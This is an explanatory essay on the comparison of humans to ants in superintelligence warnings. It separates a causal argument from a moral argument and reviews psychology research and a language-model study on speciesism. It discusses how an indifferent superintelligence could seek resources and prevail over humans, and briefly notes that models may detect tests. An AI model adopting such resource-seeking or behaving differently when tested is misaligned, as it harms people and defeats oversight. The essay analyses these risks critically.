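# The comparison of humans to ants in arguments about superintelligence, and the moral assumptions behind it

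## What the comparison says and the two arguments it can carry

People who warn about superintelligence, meaning an AI system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every cognitive task, often compare humanity's future position to that of ants. They usually tell a short story about a building project. Someone builds a dam, and the rising water drowns a colony of ants, although nobody bears the ants any ill will. The warning is that humans could one day be to a superintelligence roughly what the ants are to the builder.

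People draw two different conclusions from this story. The first is a causal claim that a powerful system with its own aims would harm humans as a side effect of pursuing them. The second is a moral claim that humans would matter less, and perhaps deserve less, once something much cleverer existed. A reader can accept either conclusion without the other, so evidence against one may not weaken the other.

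### The dam and the anthill

The best-known version comes from the physicist Stephen Hawking, who answered questions from the public on Reddit in October 2015. Max Tegmark (2015) reprinted the answers in *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* for the Future of Life Institute, which he co-founded and which works on large-scale risks from technology. A teacher had asked Hawking how to deal with students who took his warnings for a belief in "evil AI". Hawking replied that the real risk "isn't malice but competence". A superintelligent system would be extremely good at reaching its goals, and humans would be in trouble if its goals differed from theirs. He compared this to how people treat ants. His reader was probably not "an evil ant-hater who steps on ants out of malice", but if the same reader ran a hydroelectric scheme and an anthill lay where the water would go, it was "too bad for the ants". Hawking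 urged people not to "place humanity in the position of those ants".

Tegmark had already told the story himself in *Let's Get Prepared!* (2015), his reply when the website Edge asked nearly two hundred scientists and writers what they thought about machines that think. The reply lists eight common claims about AI that he considered distractions, the sixth being that AI isn't intrinsically malevolent. He agreed, but answered that its goals may one day clash with ours. "Humans don't generally hate ants", he wrote, but if they want a hydroelectric dam and there is an anthill on the site, "too bad for the ants".

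Tegmark's wording was public more than eight months before Hawking's. Boing Boing's *Very big thinkers ponder* (2015) pointed readers to the Edge replies on 21 January 2015, while UPI (2015) reported Hawking's answers on 8 October and noted that he had taken weeks to compose them. Hawking sat on the Future of Life Institute's scientific advisory board and probably took the dam example from Tegmark, though neither man's text names a source and they may have discussed it before either used it. Hawking repeated the passage in his last book, and the World Economic Forum's *These were Stephen Hawking's last bold predictions on AI, superhumans, and aliens* (2018) quotes it from there. The Future of Life Institute's *Benefits & Risks of Artificial Intelligence* also includes it almost word for word.

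Arguments from how humans treat animals are older than the dam example. In *Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vinge (1993) told readers to think of "the different ways we relate to animals" when considering what might happen to humans after greater-than-human intelligence arrives. He thought physical extinction was possible, and perhaps not the most frightening outcome. In a newspaper column apparently from 2014, Geoff Olson asked readers to consider how humans treat "creatures less intelligent than ourselves", and admitted that he had felt benign towards the ants under his paving stones but had buried their colony anyway. The column doesn't mention a dam, and Olson brings up the ants' intelligence whereas Tegmark brings up their goals, a difference that will matter later.

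### The causal argument

Two terms help describe the dam builder's attitude to the ants. *Moral regard* is the weight an agent actually gives to a being's interests or claims. *Indifference* means giving a being's interests no weight of their own, without hostility towards it. Hawking and Tegmark both say that the builder doesn't hate ants, and that the absence of hatred doesn't help the ants. The same reasoning, with humans in the ants' place, is as follows.

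1. A superintelligence has goals that leave humans out, in the sense that human interests carry no weight of their own in them.
2. Its projects use or disturb things that humans need.
3. Where humans and the system want the same things for different ends, the system can prevail.
4. So humans lose what they need, without anybody having meant them harm.

The premise about goals rests on what the philosopher Nick Bostrom named the *orthogonality thesis*, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal (one pursued for its own sake). Hawking expressed the same idea when he told another questioner that a designed AI "can in principle have any drives or goals". Strictly, the thesis is only about which combinations are possible. It implies that a superintelligence could be indifferent to humans or devoted to them, but not how likely either is.

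An argument that indifference is likely needs another basis. One is omission, since a goal can leave people out even when whoever wrote it cares about them a great deal. In Scientific American's *Max Tegmark on the Threat of a Robot Takeover*, which appeared the same month as Hawking's answers, Tegmark compared literal-minded machines to King Midas's wish that everything he touched would turn to gold. Midas loved his daughter but hadn't mentioned her in the wish, so she turned to gold when he hugged her.

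Tegmark (2014), in *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, had earlier attempted a stronger argument. He argued that words such as "happy" and "meaningful" come out of human evolution, and that a mind with a better understanding of the world might find that they don't refer to anything definite. The only goals he could find that are sure to stay well defined are stated in physical quantities, such as entropy, computing capacity, or the share of all matter that has the form of some particular organism. Humans are a historical accident and aren't the best way to arrange matter for any goal of that kind (unless someone picks humans as the organism), so a superintelligence pursuing such a goal could do better by eliminating us. This last step works for a system that maximizes a single quantity and can remove humans with few resources. It doesn't obviously work if the system can finish its goal, or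 if the goal includes limits on side effects.

In the same paper, Tegmark questions whether goals stay fixed. He observes that evolution built humans to reproduce, yet humans who understand this use contraceptives. A machine built to protect human values might come to find that aim as banal as we find compulsive reproduction. Tegmark offers this as a reason to worry about machines that start out friendly. But the mechanism doesn't seem to determine the direction of the change, so an indifferent system might also come to care about things it was not built to care about.

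The premise about resources has a more definite argument, which Hawking credits to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. Whatever its goal, a system will achieve more of it if it survives and has more resources. A very intelligent system will therefore probably seek survival and resources as steps towards nearly any goal, and it may take resources that belong to humans.

Other comparisons illustrate the argument about power, which is that the system could prevail over humans. In his Edge reply, Tegmark says that humans control tigers by being smarter than they are, not stronger. Vinge imagines being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than you do, and says you would probably find a way out within some years of your own time. The neuroscientist and philosopher Sam Harris (2016), in *How the gains we make in AI could ultimately destroy us*, uses the same factor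 of a million to argue that a machine no smarter than a team of university researchers would get through 20,000 years of human intellectual work in a week. These examples illustrate an advantage but don't establish that it would be decisive, since much of what happens in the world has to wait for experiments, construction and other people.

None of these premises is a claim about what humans are worth. In the dam story, even if ants matter as much as people do, or more than all the electricity the dam will ever produce, a builder who gives them no weight still floods the valley. The flooding would then be a terrible wrong, but it would still happen. The ants' fate depends on the builder's power and regard for them, and their actual importance can affect it only by changing that regard.

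Tegmark's use of the story fits this. His 2014 paper makes the causal argument without mentioning ants. In *Scientific American* he explains the colony's fate by saying that the builder's goals weren't aligned with those of the ants and that "you were more powerful than the ants". In a later talk, *How to get empowered, not overpowered, by AI*, he replaces the ants with the West African black rhino and remarks that its extinction wasn't the work of evil rhinoceros haters. The argument still works, even though many people prize rhinos highly. The Edge list also puts the two subjects under separate numbers. Tegmark uses the ants to answer the claim that AI isn't malevolent. The next item is the claim that humans *deserve* to be replaced. He replies, without mentioning ants, that one should ask any parent how they would feel about a machine replacing their child.

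One complication is that real people aren't quite indifferent to ants. Harris notes that we sometimes take pains not to harm them and step over them on the pavement, yet when we put up a building we annihilate them "without a qualm". A little notation makes this less puzzling. Let *w* be the weight an agent gives to the ants' interests, *L* the loss that its project would cause them, and *p* the price, to the agent, of sparing them. The agent spares the ants when

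*w* × *L* > *p*.

A very small *w* is enough to make someone step over an ant, which takes almost no effort, but not enough to make them move a dam, which costs a fortune. Under strict indifference *w* is zero, and the ants survive only when sparing them requires no sacrifice at all. The numbered form of the causal argument assumes a *w* of zero. The argument can also work with a *w* that is merely small, but then someone has to show that sparing humanity would require a large sacrifice from a superintelligence. The dam story doesn't show this, because it simply assumes a large sacrifice. For a system with vast resources, leaving humans alone might be more like stepping over an ant.

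### The moral argument

Hawking spoke of the builder's goals, but many retellings emphasize the ants' inferiority instead. The headline of The Independent's *Stephen Hawking*, a news report on the same answers, describes AI wiping out humanity "when it gets too clever as humans will be like ants". Undark's *When Artificial Intelligence Gets Too Clever by Half* retells the dam story and then explains it by our present power over "less intelligent beings". In a Big Think video, Tegmark gives his usual account, in which he doesn't hate ants and wouldn't go out of his way to stomp on one, but the accompanying introduction includes a warning that machines may see us as "nothing more than ants". Harris moves from one idea to the other within a few sentences. He starts with the danger of a slight divergence between the machines' goals and ours, asks us to think about "how we relate to ants", and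 ends with machines that could treat us "with similar disregard".

The builder's state of mind also varies. In *Scientific American* the builder discovers the anthill just before turning on the water, thinks about it and carries on. Undark's engineers "don't care or even notice". A builder who knowingly floods the colony has made some judgement about its worth, at least relative to the dam, while one who never noticed it has not. The causal argument works with either version, but the version in which the builder knows and proceeds raises the question of why the builder thinks so little of ants, and the natural answer is that they are only ants.

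Written out, that answer becomes a second argument.

1. Humans give ants very little regard.
2. They do so because ants stand so far below them in cognitive ability.
3. What holds for humans and ants holds generally: the regard that others give a being, or owe it, falls as its cognitive distance below them grows.
4. A superintelligence would stand as far above humans as humans stand above ants.
5. So a superintelligence would give humans very little regard, or would owe them very little.

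The argument depends mostly on its third line, the *gap premise*. This premise generalises from a single pair of species to every possible pair of minds, including pairs in which one mind is a machine.

The conclusion joins two claims with an "or". The first is a prediction that a superintelligence *would give* us little regard. The second is that it would *owe* us little, which is a claim about our *moral status*, the standing a being has when it matters morally in its own right, so that others can wrong it. Premises about what people do to ants, and why, don't establish a conclusion about status, since people have often given very little regard to other people whom they were plainly wronging. To support the second claim, the argument must start from the premise that humans are *right* to give ants so little regard, and that the cognitive gap is what makes it right. Someone who thinks we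 treat ants badly could accept the entire prediction and conclude only that a superintelligence would wrong us on an enormous scale.

The difference between the two arguments matters in practice. If a superintelligence merely wouldn't care about us, we would still have a disaster to avert and grounds for complaint. If it owed us nothing, we would have no grounds for complaint, and some people might even start to doubt that the outcome was a disaster. *Introduction to Artificial Consciousness* (2025) describes a similar worry that, on views that tie moral status to cognitive or emotional capacity, artificial agents of superhuman status could acquire a "legitimate dominant claim" on scarce resources, even at humanity's expense. This goes further than Hawking's dam example, which gives no reason to think the flood is legitimate.

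The prediction is hard to reconcile with the orthogonality thesis. If almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, we can infer almost nothing about how much a system cares for us from the fact that it is far more intelligent than we are, yet the prediction depends on that inference. Anyone who uses the ants to argue both that intelligence doesn't fix a system's goals and that great intelligence brings contempt for lesser minds has to give up one of the claims or explain why regard for others is a special case. Hawking himself warned against assuming that machines will have the kinds of goals that evolved creatures have. Another respondent to the 2015 question on Edge complained that most prophecies about AI, cheerful and gloomy alike, rest on a "false analogy" between human nature and computer nature. That complaint does little to weaken the causal argument, whose premises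 don't come from human psychology, but it greatly weakens an inference from how humans feel about ants to how a machine would feel about humans.

We can easily imagine beings who are far above ants and still care about them. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer writes a series of mock memoirs by humans who are devoted to ants. In one, a man drops his work on a bridge for the colony and runs to spear an anteater, caring more about killing it than about his own safety. In another, humans have filled other planets with laboratories that serve the ants, who remain on Earth and don't know what a planet is. Conitzer is asking whether ants could ever have given such servants sensible instructions, and he admits that the premise requires some suspension of disbelief. His memoirs are not evidence of how real machines would behave. But they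 describe, without contradiction, humans who are as far above ants as we are and whose regard for ants is nearly total.

The premise about the size of the gap is also open to doubt. Hawking thought that an intelligence explosion, in which machines repeatedly improve their own design, might leave them further above us than we are above snails. Vinge distinguished two ways of being above us. A weakly superhuman system is something like a human mind running very fast, while a strongly superhuman one differs in kind. He doubted that a dog's mind, run at enormous speed for a thousand years, would produce any human insight. Harris's researchers, running at a million times normal speed, would be weakly superhuman. Such a machine might easily defeat us, which is all the causal argument requires, without being to us as we are to ants, because it would think the kinds of thoughts we think. Conitzer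 suspects that many people who work on directing superintelligent AI implicitly have in mind a smaller gap than the one between people and ants.

The two arguments connect at one point. If the moral argument's prediction were true, it would supply the causal argument's premise that the system's goals leave humans out, which is probably why people blend the two so easily in conversation. But that premise could also be true for other reasons. Midas turned his daughter to gold without having a low opinion of her. So even if the moral argument failed completely, the causal argument would lose only one possible support, which it doesn't need.

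### Two readings of the gap premise

The gap premise can be read in two ways. Here *b* stands for the cognitive capacities of the being whose standing is in question, and *j* for those of whoever is judging it. (A single number for either is crude, as Vinge's dog example suggests, but it will do here.) On the *own-capacities reading*, the weight *w* depends on *b* alone, so ants get little weight because their own capacities are limited. On the *distance reading*, *w* depends on *j* − *b* and shrinks as that difference grows, so ants get little weight because their capacities are so far below ours.

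These readings are indistinguishable as long as the judges are always human. With *j* fixed, a lower *b* means a wider gap, so both readings give low weight to ants and more to apes. They give different weights only when the judge changes, as would happen with the arrival of a superintelligence.

Ants lived on Earth long before humans did, and they lost no capacities when humans evolved. They still foraged, built and defended their nests. On the own-capacities reading, their moral status therefore stayed the same, even though humans brought them danger. On the distance reading, it fell, at least in relation to humans. Likewise, humans will reason, talk and plan as well the day after a superintelligence appears as they did the day before. Only the distance reading implies that the arrival of something cleverer lowers our standing.

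Much of the philosophical literature on moral status concerns a being's own properties. *Artificial Persons* (2026), for example, holds that sentience isn't enough to make an animal our normative peer. Its criterion is a set of higher faculties, in particular the capacities to be reasonable and to be rational. Whether a being has these faculties doesn't depend on who is observing it. Relative scales are also common. *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (2026) sorts possible machines by whether their sentience is well below, near or well above the human level. Such a scale needn't commit anyone to the distance reading, however, because humans may simply be a convenient reference point, and moving that point wouldn't change the sentience being measured.

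The own-capacities reading is less comforting than it may seem, for two reasons. First, it implies that our standing won't change, but that standing may have been low all along. Someone could hold that human capacities never justified a high standing and that we have overrated ourselves. The arrival of a superintelligence would then reveal our low standing without causing it. Second, a being can keep all its standing and still lose out to another whose standing is greater. This is how the "legitimate dominant claim" would work: human interests would count as much as they always had, but the superintelligence's would outweigh them. That is a real worry, but it depends on status continuing to rise above the human level, which the ant comparison doesn't show.

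The distance reading has odd results as an account of what agents *owe*. The cleverest person in a town would owe the least to everyone else in it. Two judges of unequal ability could give very different weights to the same child's pain without either being mistaken. An agent could reduce its obligations by making itself cleverer. A defender might answer that only a very large difference in intelligence counts. That avoids the problem with the townsperson, but the defender then has to say how large the difference must be and why it matters at that point. The most natural answers, that the lower party can't reason or can't understand a claim, are again about that party's own capacities.

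The distance reading makes sense as an account of what agents *would give*, since sympathy could well weaken with distance. Vinge offers an example that involves no machine. He imagines an immortal person whose mind grows until it is vastly greater than it was, and asks what "fellow-feeling" it could have with the soul it started as. The distance comes entirely from the later mind's growth, since the earlier self has lost nothing. Vinge leaves this as a question, and it concerns feeling, so it doesn't support the claim that the greater mind would owe its former self less.

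I think the ant comparison is most frightening when it combines the two readings. The distance reading supplies only the idea that our standing is about to fall, and the own-capacities reading supplies only the idea that the fall would be justified.

### The other ways in which ants differ from us

Ants differ from humans in many ways besides intelligence, and several of these differences seem at least as relevant to why people disregard them. This challenges the second premise of the moral argument, not yet questioned here, that people disregard ants *because* of the cognitive gap. The table compares ants with humans, and humans with a hypothetical superintelligence, in these respects.

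| Difference | Ants in relation to humans | Humans in relation to a superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive distance | Very large | Very large, by assumption |
| Sentience | In doubt | As certain as it is for anyone |
| Shared language | None | Humans can state things in words that the system understands |
| Making claims | Ants don't object, ask for terms or appeal to reasons | Humans do all of these |
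| Plans of life | None that we know of | Humans have projects that run over decades |
| Origin | Neither made the other | Humans made the system, or made what made it |

The two columns are alike only in the top row. Conitzer himself points out the mismatch in the last row, since humans and ants both evolved, while we created AI. Other possible factors, such as size or how little an ant looks like us, don't fit neatly into a table. A magazine essay from the University of Illinois suggests that people relate more readily to animals that resemble them, which would explain some of our coolness towards ants without reference to their intelligence.

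The row on language needs a qualification. Conitzer's devoted humans can tell the ants where food and predators are but can't explain infectious disease to them, and he thinks a superintelligence might have options that human concepts fit just as badly. We might not be able to follow its explanations, but we could still tell it that we object, and it would understand us. An ant can't do that, and being understood seems more important for making a claim on someone than understanding everything in return.

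The dam story can't show which of these differences accounts for our treatment of ants, because ants differ from us in all of these ways at once. To test whether the gap in ability explains it, we would have to vary the gap while holding the other differences fixed, or the reverse. We could consider a creature far below us in ability that nevertheless spoke and pleaded, or one close to us in ability that felt nothing and wanted nothing. If we hold ants in low regard because we doubt that they feel anything, then their case doesn't support the gap premise, and the comparison alone gives humans, who certainly feel things, no reason for fear.

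Language and planning depend on cognitive ability, which is a large part of why they are so hard to separate from it in practice. One could therefore reply that ants lack them because they have so little mind, and that the other differences are just the cognitive gap under different names. But language and planning depend on the ant's *own* ability. If ants count for little because they can't make claims, the explanation is about *b*, and humans can make claims however large *j* becomes. Sentience may not follow intelligence closely at all. So anyone who makes this reply successfully has to give up the distance reading.

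The choice of animal also greatly affects the argument, though this goes unnoticed. In Axios' *Elon Musk*, a report of an interview, Musk warns that humans could end up like monkeys, confined to small pockets of the Earth. Tegmark uses tigers that live under human control and rhinos that have died out. All these animals are far less intelligent than we are, and people's treatment of them ranges from extermination to expensive protection, often of the same species at different times. The ant is one of the animals that the fewest people feel anything for.

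*Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity* treats our relations with animals as a partial analogy and adds two others from the ethics literature: contact with intelligent aliens, and the relation between ordinary people and biologically augmented "super-humans". The augmented humans are the more useful analogy here. However far they rose above everyone else, ordinary people would still speak, object and make plans, so the gap would be wide but nearly everything else in the table would stay as it is among humans now. I suspect most people's first reaction to that case is quite unlike their reaction to the anthill.

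## Whether people disregard ants because ants are less intelligent

Psychologists test whether people disregard an animal because of the gap in ability by describing the animal, changing one fact about it and seeing whether people's answers change. Most of this work uses pigs, dogs, monkeys and chimpanzees, so applying it to ants takes some extrapolation. But the premise that a gap in ability leads to disregard is supposed to hold for any two minds, so if it fails for pigs and chimpanzees, nobody should take it for granted in other cases.

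### Making an animal cleverer

Intelligence does make some difference. Piazza and Loughnan (2016), in *When meat gets personal, animals' minds matter less*, asked 59 Americans to imagine that scientists on another planet had discovered plant-eating animals called trablans, and that one of the scientists wanted to hunt them for meat. Some participants read that trablans used tools and solved problems, while the others read that trablans often failed to learn even simple rules. On a seven-point scale of moral standing, built from questions such as whether it would be wrong to eat them, the clever trablans averaged 5.17 and the dull ones 3.73. When participants voted on the hunt, 93.5% of those who had read about clever trablans wanted to leave them alone, compared with 60.7% of those who had read about dull ones.

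So most people voted to spare even an animal described as stupid, at least when the scientists had enough other food. It is also unclear what the word "intelligent" conveyed to participants. Piazza and Loughnan point out that people who think an animal is clever tend to think it feels more, so some participants may have been protecting an animal they pictured as more able to suffer.

Intelligence seems to affect people's moral regard for an animal less when they eat that animal themselves. In a second experiment, 143 British pork eaters read that pigs, tapirs or trablans were either cleverer or duller than dogs, and then rated the animal's moral standing from 0 to 100. Being clever added about 23 points for trablans, 16 for tapirs and 9 for pigs, and only the pigs' gain was not statistically significant. But a direct test of whether the effect differed among the three animals found no significant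 difference (p = 0.319), so the experiment doesn't quite establish that intelligence matters less for pigs. The average ratings are more informative than the gains, because clever pigs averaged 53 and dull tapirs 62, and that order would be reversed if regard depended on cognitive ability alone.

A third experiment gives firmer support. Piazza and Loughnan had 117 people read about the minds of pigs and then either give their own view or predict the view of "John", who owns a dog and loves bacon. Learning that pigs are clever raised the standing that participants expected John to give pigs from 29 to 60, but raised the standing they themselves gave pigs only from 33 to 43. This time the difference between the two effects was significant (p = 0.018), and the same pattern appeared in another sample of 168.

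The builder in Hawking's story is in much the same position as the pork eater, because he wants something he can only have at the animals' expense. If wanting it makes people set aside what they know about an animal's mind, then he disregards the ants partly because he wants a dam. Danger may be another reason. In earlier research that Piazza and Loughnan describe, people judged an animal's standing partly by how harmful it was, separately from how much mind it had, and ants bite, sting and get into kitchens.

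### Mental capacity against species membership

In real life, humans are nearly always more intelligent than the animals they are compared with, so this evidence doesn't show how much of the preference for humans comes from ability. In *Humans first*, Caviola, Schubert and colleagues (2022) separated species from ability in six studies with 2,217 American participants. In the first, 250 people read about chimpanzees and cognitively impaired humans solving puzzles side by side. Some of each species had lower mental capacities and some had higher ones. The researchers told participants that a human and a chimpanzee at the same level had exactly the same capacities, and that all of them could feel pain equally. Participants then chose who should get a life-saving medicine when there was enough for only one. A second study, with 253 people, extended the range to include humans and chimpanzees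 with mental capacities at and above the normal human level.

| Capacities in the study | More capable party | Human first | Equally right | Chimpanzee first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below the normal human level | Human | 85.6% | 13.6% | 0.8% |
| Below the normal human level | Neither (both lower) | 77.2% | 20.4% | 2.4% |
| Below the normal human level | Chimpanzee | 66.0% | 20.4% | 13.6% |
| Up to and above the human level | Human | 85.0% | 13.4% | 1.6% |
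| Up to and above the human level | Neither | 70.0% | 26.9% | 3.1% |
| Up to and above the human level | Chimpanzee | 53.3% | 17.8% | 28.9% |

Most participants put the human first even when the chimpanzee was equally or more able, so ability alone does not explain the preference. Ability still had some effect, since the share who put the human first fell from 85% when the human was more able to 70% when the two were equal and 53% when the chimpanzee was more able. Caviola and colleagues conclude that both species and ability count, and that species counts for more.

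A defender of the gap premise could reply that people were judging each individual by what is normal for its kind, and chimpanzees are normally less able than humans. The third study tested this on 559 people, using invented extraterrestrials called Atlans. One group read that Atlans typically had advanced minds, another read that they typically had basic ones, and a third read about monkeys. Averaged over four choices, 55% put the human before Atlans when Atlans were typically advanced and 60% did when they were typically basic, which isn't a significant difference. The figure for monkeys was 85%.

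That last number is surprising, because the individual monkeys and Atlans in the choices were described as having the same capacities. A further study with 249 people again found a gap: 57% would actively harm a monkey to help a human, but only 35% would harm an Atlan. Participants rated typical monkeys and typical Atlans about equal in mental capacity and in likeness to humans, but saw the monkey as much more of an animal. Caviola and colleagues suggest that people may value creatures less simply for being animals, though they call this exploratory and acknowledge that a brilliant monkey may just be harder to imagine than a brilliant alien. If they are right, ants have low standing partly because people class them as animals.

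When both candidates belonged to the same species, people were more willing to rank chimpanzees by ability than to rank humans that way. In the second study, 62% preferred to save the more capable of two chimpanzees. Fewer people applied the same rule to two humans, but about half (51%) still did, while 47% said it was equally right to save either human.

Caviola, Everett and Faber (2019), in *The moral standing of animals*, also found that people value some species less than others even after the analysis accounts for their beliefs about the animals' intelligence and sentience. In a later review, *Becoming speciesist*, Caviola, Wilks and colleagues (2025) describe people as relying both on what a being can do and on what group it belongs to.

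These studies all vary the being that people judge, but a test of the distance reading has to vary the judge, which very few studies do. Comparing children with adults offers a rough test, since children are on average less cognitively able. Wilks, Caviola and colleagues (2021) gave 622 children and adults choices between saving humans and saving dogs or pigs. Almost all the adults saved one human over even 100 animals. Children aged five to nine often saved several dogs over one human, and many valued a dog's life as much as a person's. This difference is consistent with the distance reading, on which an abler judge gives less weight to the same animal. However, the children also valued pigs less than dogs, even though pigs are at least roughly as clever and so about as distant from the children in intelligence. Something other than intelligence probably explains that preference, and children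 may simply not have finished learning which animals adults care about.

The experiments are good evidence about why people put humans first, but weaker evidence about why they put ants last. Someone can save a human first and still give the other party some weight, just as a parent who rescues her own child first can still value the neighbour's child. Ability might also matter more at the bottom of the scale than it does between humans and chimpanzees, and the participants were mostly Americans answering hypothetical questions online for small payments. Still, the simple version of the premise, that the gap in intelligence alone determines how much regard people give, has done badly wherever anyone has tested it.

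### Whether ants feel anything

People might also disregard ants because they doubt that ants have any experiences. Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007), in *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, asked people to compare thirteen characters, including adults, a baby, several animals, a robot and God, on eighteen mental capacities. The answers varied mostly along two dimensions, which they called experience (capacities such as hunger, fear, pain and joy) and agency (capacities such as self-control, memory, planning and thought). Reluctance to harm a character correlated mainly with its perceived capacity for experience, and readiness to punish it correlated mainly with its perceived agency.

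Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017), in *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life*, replicated the original result but argued that it was premature to conclude that people see mental life as having just these two parts. Their objection is to the number of parts, so it doesn't undermine the finding that people can think a being, such as a baby, feels a great deal without thinking it clever.

Scientific opinion on whether insects feel has shifted. The New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness, which a group of scientists and philosophers launched in April 2024, states that there is strong scientific support for attributing conscious experience to mammals and birds. It also states that there is "at least a realistic possibility" of conscious experience in all other vertebrates and many invertebrates, including insects. The signatories add that where such a possibility exists, it is irresponsible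 to ignore it in decisions that affect the animal. Someone can therefore sign the declaration while thinking that insects probably feel nothing.

Much of the evidence on whether ants feel pain comes from their relatives. In 2022, Matilda Gibbons, Lars Chittka and colleagues published an experiment in which bumblebees chose between painfully hot feeders and cool ones. The bees avoided the hot feeders when the cool ones held rich sugar solution, but used them more as the sugar in the cool feeders got weaker. A fixed reflex to avoid heat wouldn't produce that trade-off. A review by Gibbons and colleagues in the same year assessed several orders of insects against eight criteria for pain. Adult flies and cockroaches met the most criteria. The order that contains ants, bees and wasps met fewer, but a criterion often goes unmet only because nobody has done the experiment.

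Erik Frank and colleagues reported in 2024 that Florida carpenter ants bite off a nestmate's leg when the wound is high up on it, and clean the wound when it is lower down. This care saves lives, but it doesn't show whether the injured ant suffers, because evolution could produce good wound care in creatures that feel nothing.

Doubt about sentience and low intelligence are different grounds for disregard, and a little notation shows how they come apart. Suppose that only beings that can feel have interests that count. Let *s* be the probability that a being can feel and *v* the weight its interests deserve if it can. The weight that a careful agent gives it is then

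*w* = *s* × *v*.

Doubt about whether ants are sentient lowers *s*, while their low intelligence, if it matters in itself, lowers *v*. If better experiments raise *s*, someone who disregards ants because *s* is low should change their behaviour, even though the ants are no more intelligent than before. Those experiments would not be a reason to change for someone who disregards ants because *v* is low.

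Since humans plainly feel, only the second ground applies to humans facing a superintelligence. A machine that felt nothing itself might conceivably doubt that humans have experiences, but that doubt would not be about their intelligence, and becoming more intelligent should help the machine resolve it.

In the experiments on chimpanzees, Caviola and colleagues told participants that every individual could feel pain equally, but ability still shifted participants' choices somewhat. So people give some weight to ability apart from the capacity to feel, and doubts about sentience can't fully explain the choices.

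### Siding with one's own species

The largest factor in *Humans first* was species membership, and philosophers disagree about whether it is a respectable reason. Peter Singer and others call it speciesism, a prejudice of the same kind as racism. Bernard Williams gives the best-known defence in *The Human Prejudice*. He argues that people who put humans first need not believe that humans are more important in some absolute sense, only that they are more important *to us*. He thinks the idea of importance to the universe is left over from a religious picture of the world, and that without that picture there is no scale on which humans could rank high or low.

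Insects are among his examples. He doesn't think that having reason to use insecticides commits us to claiming that it is simply better for humans to flourish at the insects' expense. He adds that if any product of evolution is spectacular, it is the variety of insects. Pointing to our culture or intelligence wouldn't help justify that claim either, because our high opinion of these things is itself one of the human preferences that need defending.

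His critics reply that "it's a human being" is then no better a reason than "he's white". Williams answers that racists who had to justify themselves relied on further claims, for example about intelligence, and those claims were false. But people who hear that there are humans in a burning building don't need any further claim before they send help. He also points out that racists treat how "we" should treat "them" as the only question, even though the people they discriminate against can speak for themselves. With other animals it is the only question, because they can't ask for a justification or understand one.

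To show what kind of reason species membership is, Williams imagines aliens who are benevolent, reasonable and much better than we are at running peaceful societies. They propose to rid us of our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities. Some humans collaborate and others resist under the banner "Defend humanity". The resisters appeal to species loyalty, a concept Williams thinks we already use whenever we give someone special consideration for being human. We rarely notice it because no other animal can appeal to a loyalty of its own. He then imagines fair-minded aliens who conclude that this part of the universe will never improve until humans are gone. Anyone who has given up species loyalty on principle might have to agree with them, he argues, and the only question left at that point is "Which side are you on?"

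Williams also comments on an argument that closely resembles the ant comparison. Robert Nozick suggested that if our greater intelligence entitled us to eat animals, then visitors as far above us as we are above animals would be entitled to eat us. Williams replies that a meat eater may care about the absolute level of an animal's understanding (the own-capacities reading) and not about how far it falls below ours (the distance reading). On the own-capacities reading, the visitors' greater intelligence doesn't entitle them to eat us.

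If Williams is right and loyalty explains most of our disregard, the corresponding danger from AI would be a machine that favors machines. Even if it were no more intelligent than we are, such a machine would put a simple chatbot before a brilliant human, much as most participants put an impaired human before a more capable chimpanzee. A far more intelligent machine without that loyalty would not have this reason to disregard us.

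An AI might not have that loyalty. Caviola and colleagues speculate that people's preference for their own species extends an evolved habit of favouring their own group. Machines have no such evolutionary history, though they may learn the habit from what people write. A machine might also define its own group in different ways, as copies of itself, all AI systems, or everyone it can talk to, including us.

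Many people accept that members of other species may favour their own kind, as humans do, but only up to a point. In one of the *Humans first* studies, with 394 participants, 79% said that a human who could feed either trapped humans or trapped chimpanzees should choose the humans. When the rescuer was a chimpanzee, 60% said it should choose the chimpanzees. Another study, with 214 participants, asked about Atlans, aliens as able as humans. In that study, 56% thought a human should save a human before an Atlan, while 40% thought an Atlan should save an Atlan before a human. Asked how an Atlan should choose between a human and a member of a third species, 72% said it should flip a coin. If people extended this attitude to machines, a fair number would accept that an AI may favour other AIs, but few would expect it to disregard humans because they are human.

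Loyalty to our species has two weaknesses as an explanation of our attitude to ants. Ants and dogs are equally outside our species, so loyalty can't explain why people treat them differently. The difference must come from something else, such as ability, doubts about whether ants feel, or fondness. Loyalty also gives people a reason to put their own species first, but not a reason to disregard others entirely. Williams himself regards concern for animals as part of a humane outlook and grants that critics of speciesism often have a point about particular policies.

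### How language models rank humans, animals and AIs

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, are so far the only non-humans researchers can question about this. In *Speciesism in AI*, Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025) gave the chimpanzee dilemmas from *Humans first* to seven models from 2024 and the first half of 2025, asking each question fifty times. When the human and the chimpanzee had equal capacities, all seven models chose the midpoint of the scale, meaning no preference. When the chimpanzee was more capable, five favoured the chimpanzee and two chose the midpoint. When the human was more capable, six favoured the human, more decisively than people had. Judging by these answers, the models weigh capacity and ignore species, which is nearly the reverse of what people do.

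This is the most troubling result so far for anyone worried about the ant comparison, because a system that judges purely by capacity would put a more capable machine above a human. But the same models behaved differently on other tasks. When asked which of two sinking boats to save, they nearly always chose one human over as many as 100 dogs or pigs, a stronger preference than adults showed. Jotautaitė and colleagues tentatively suggest that the models assume humans are more capable unless told otherwise, but other reasons, such as a human's longer life, would also fit.

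An animal's mental capacity explains less of the models' responses when they write freely. The researchers asked four models to continue sentences about killing, processing or eating various animals. For pigs, cows and chickens, 59% of the continuations were neutral or approving. For cats, dogs and dolphins, the models refused or objected 95% of the time. Pigs are about as clever as dogs, so the difference seems to reflect the customs of the societies whose texts the models learned from much more than the animals' intelligence. Piazza and Loughnan found the same inconsistency in people who eat pork.

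The wording of the dilemmas may also have led the models to weigh mental capacity. The dilemmas include little about the two patients except their species and mental capacity, and a model may simply be influenced by whatever details a question includes. Jotautaitė and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether the models would have favoured a morally irrelevant trait if the text had stressed that instead. The published questionnaires are probably also in the models' training data, and some recent models may detect that they are being tested.

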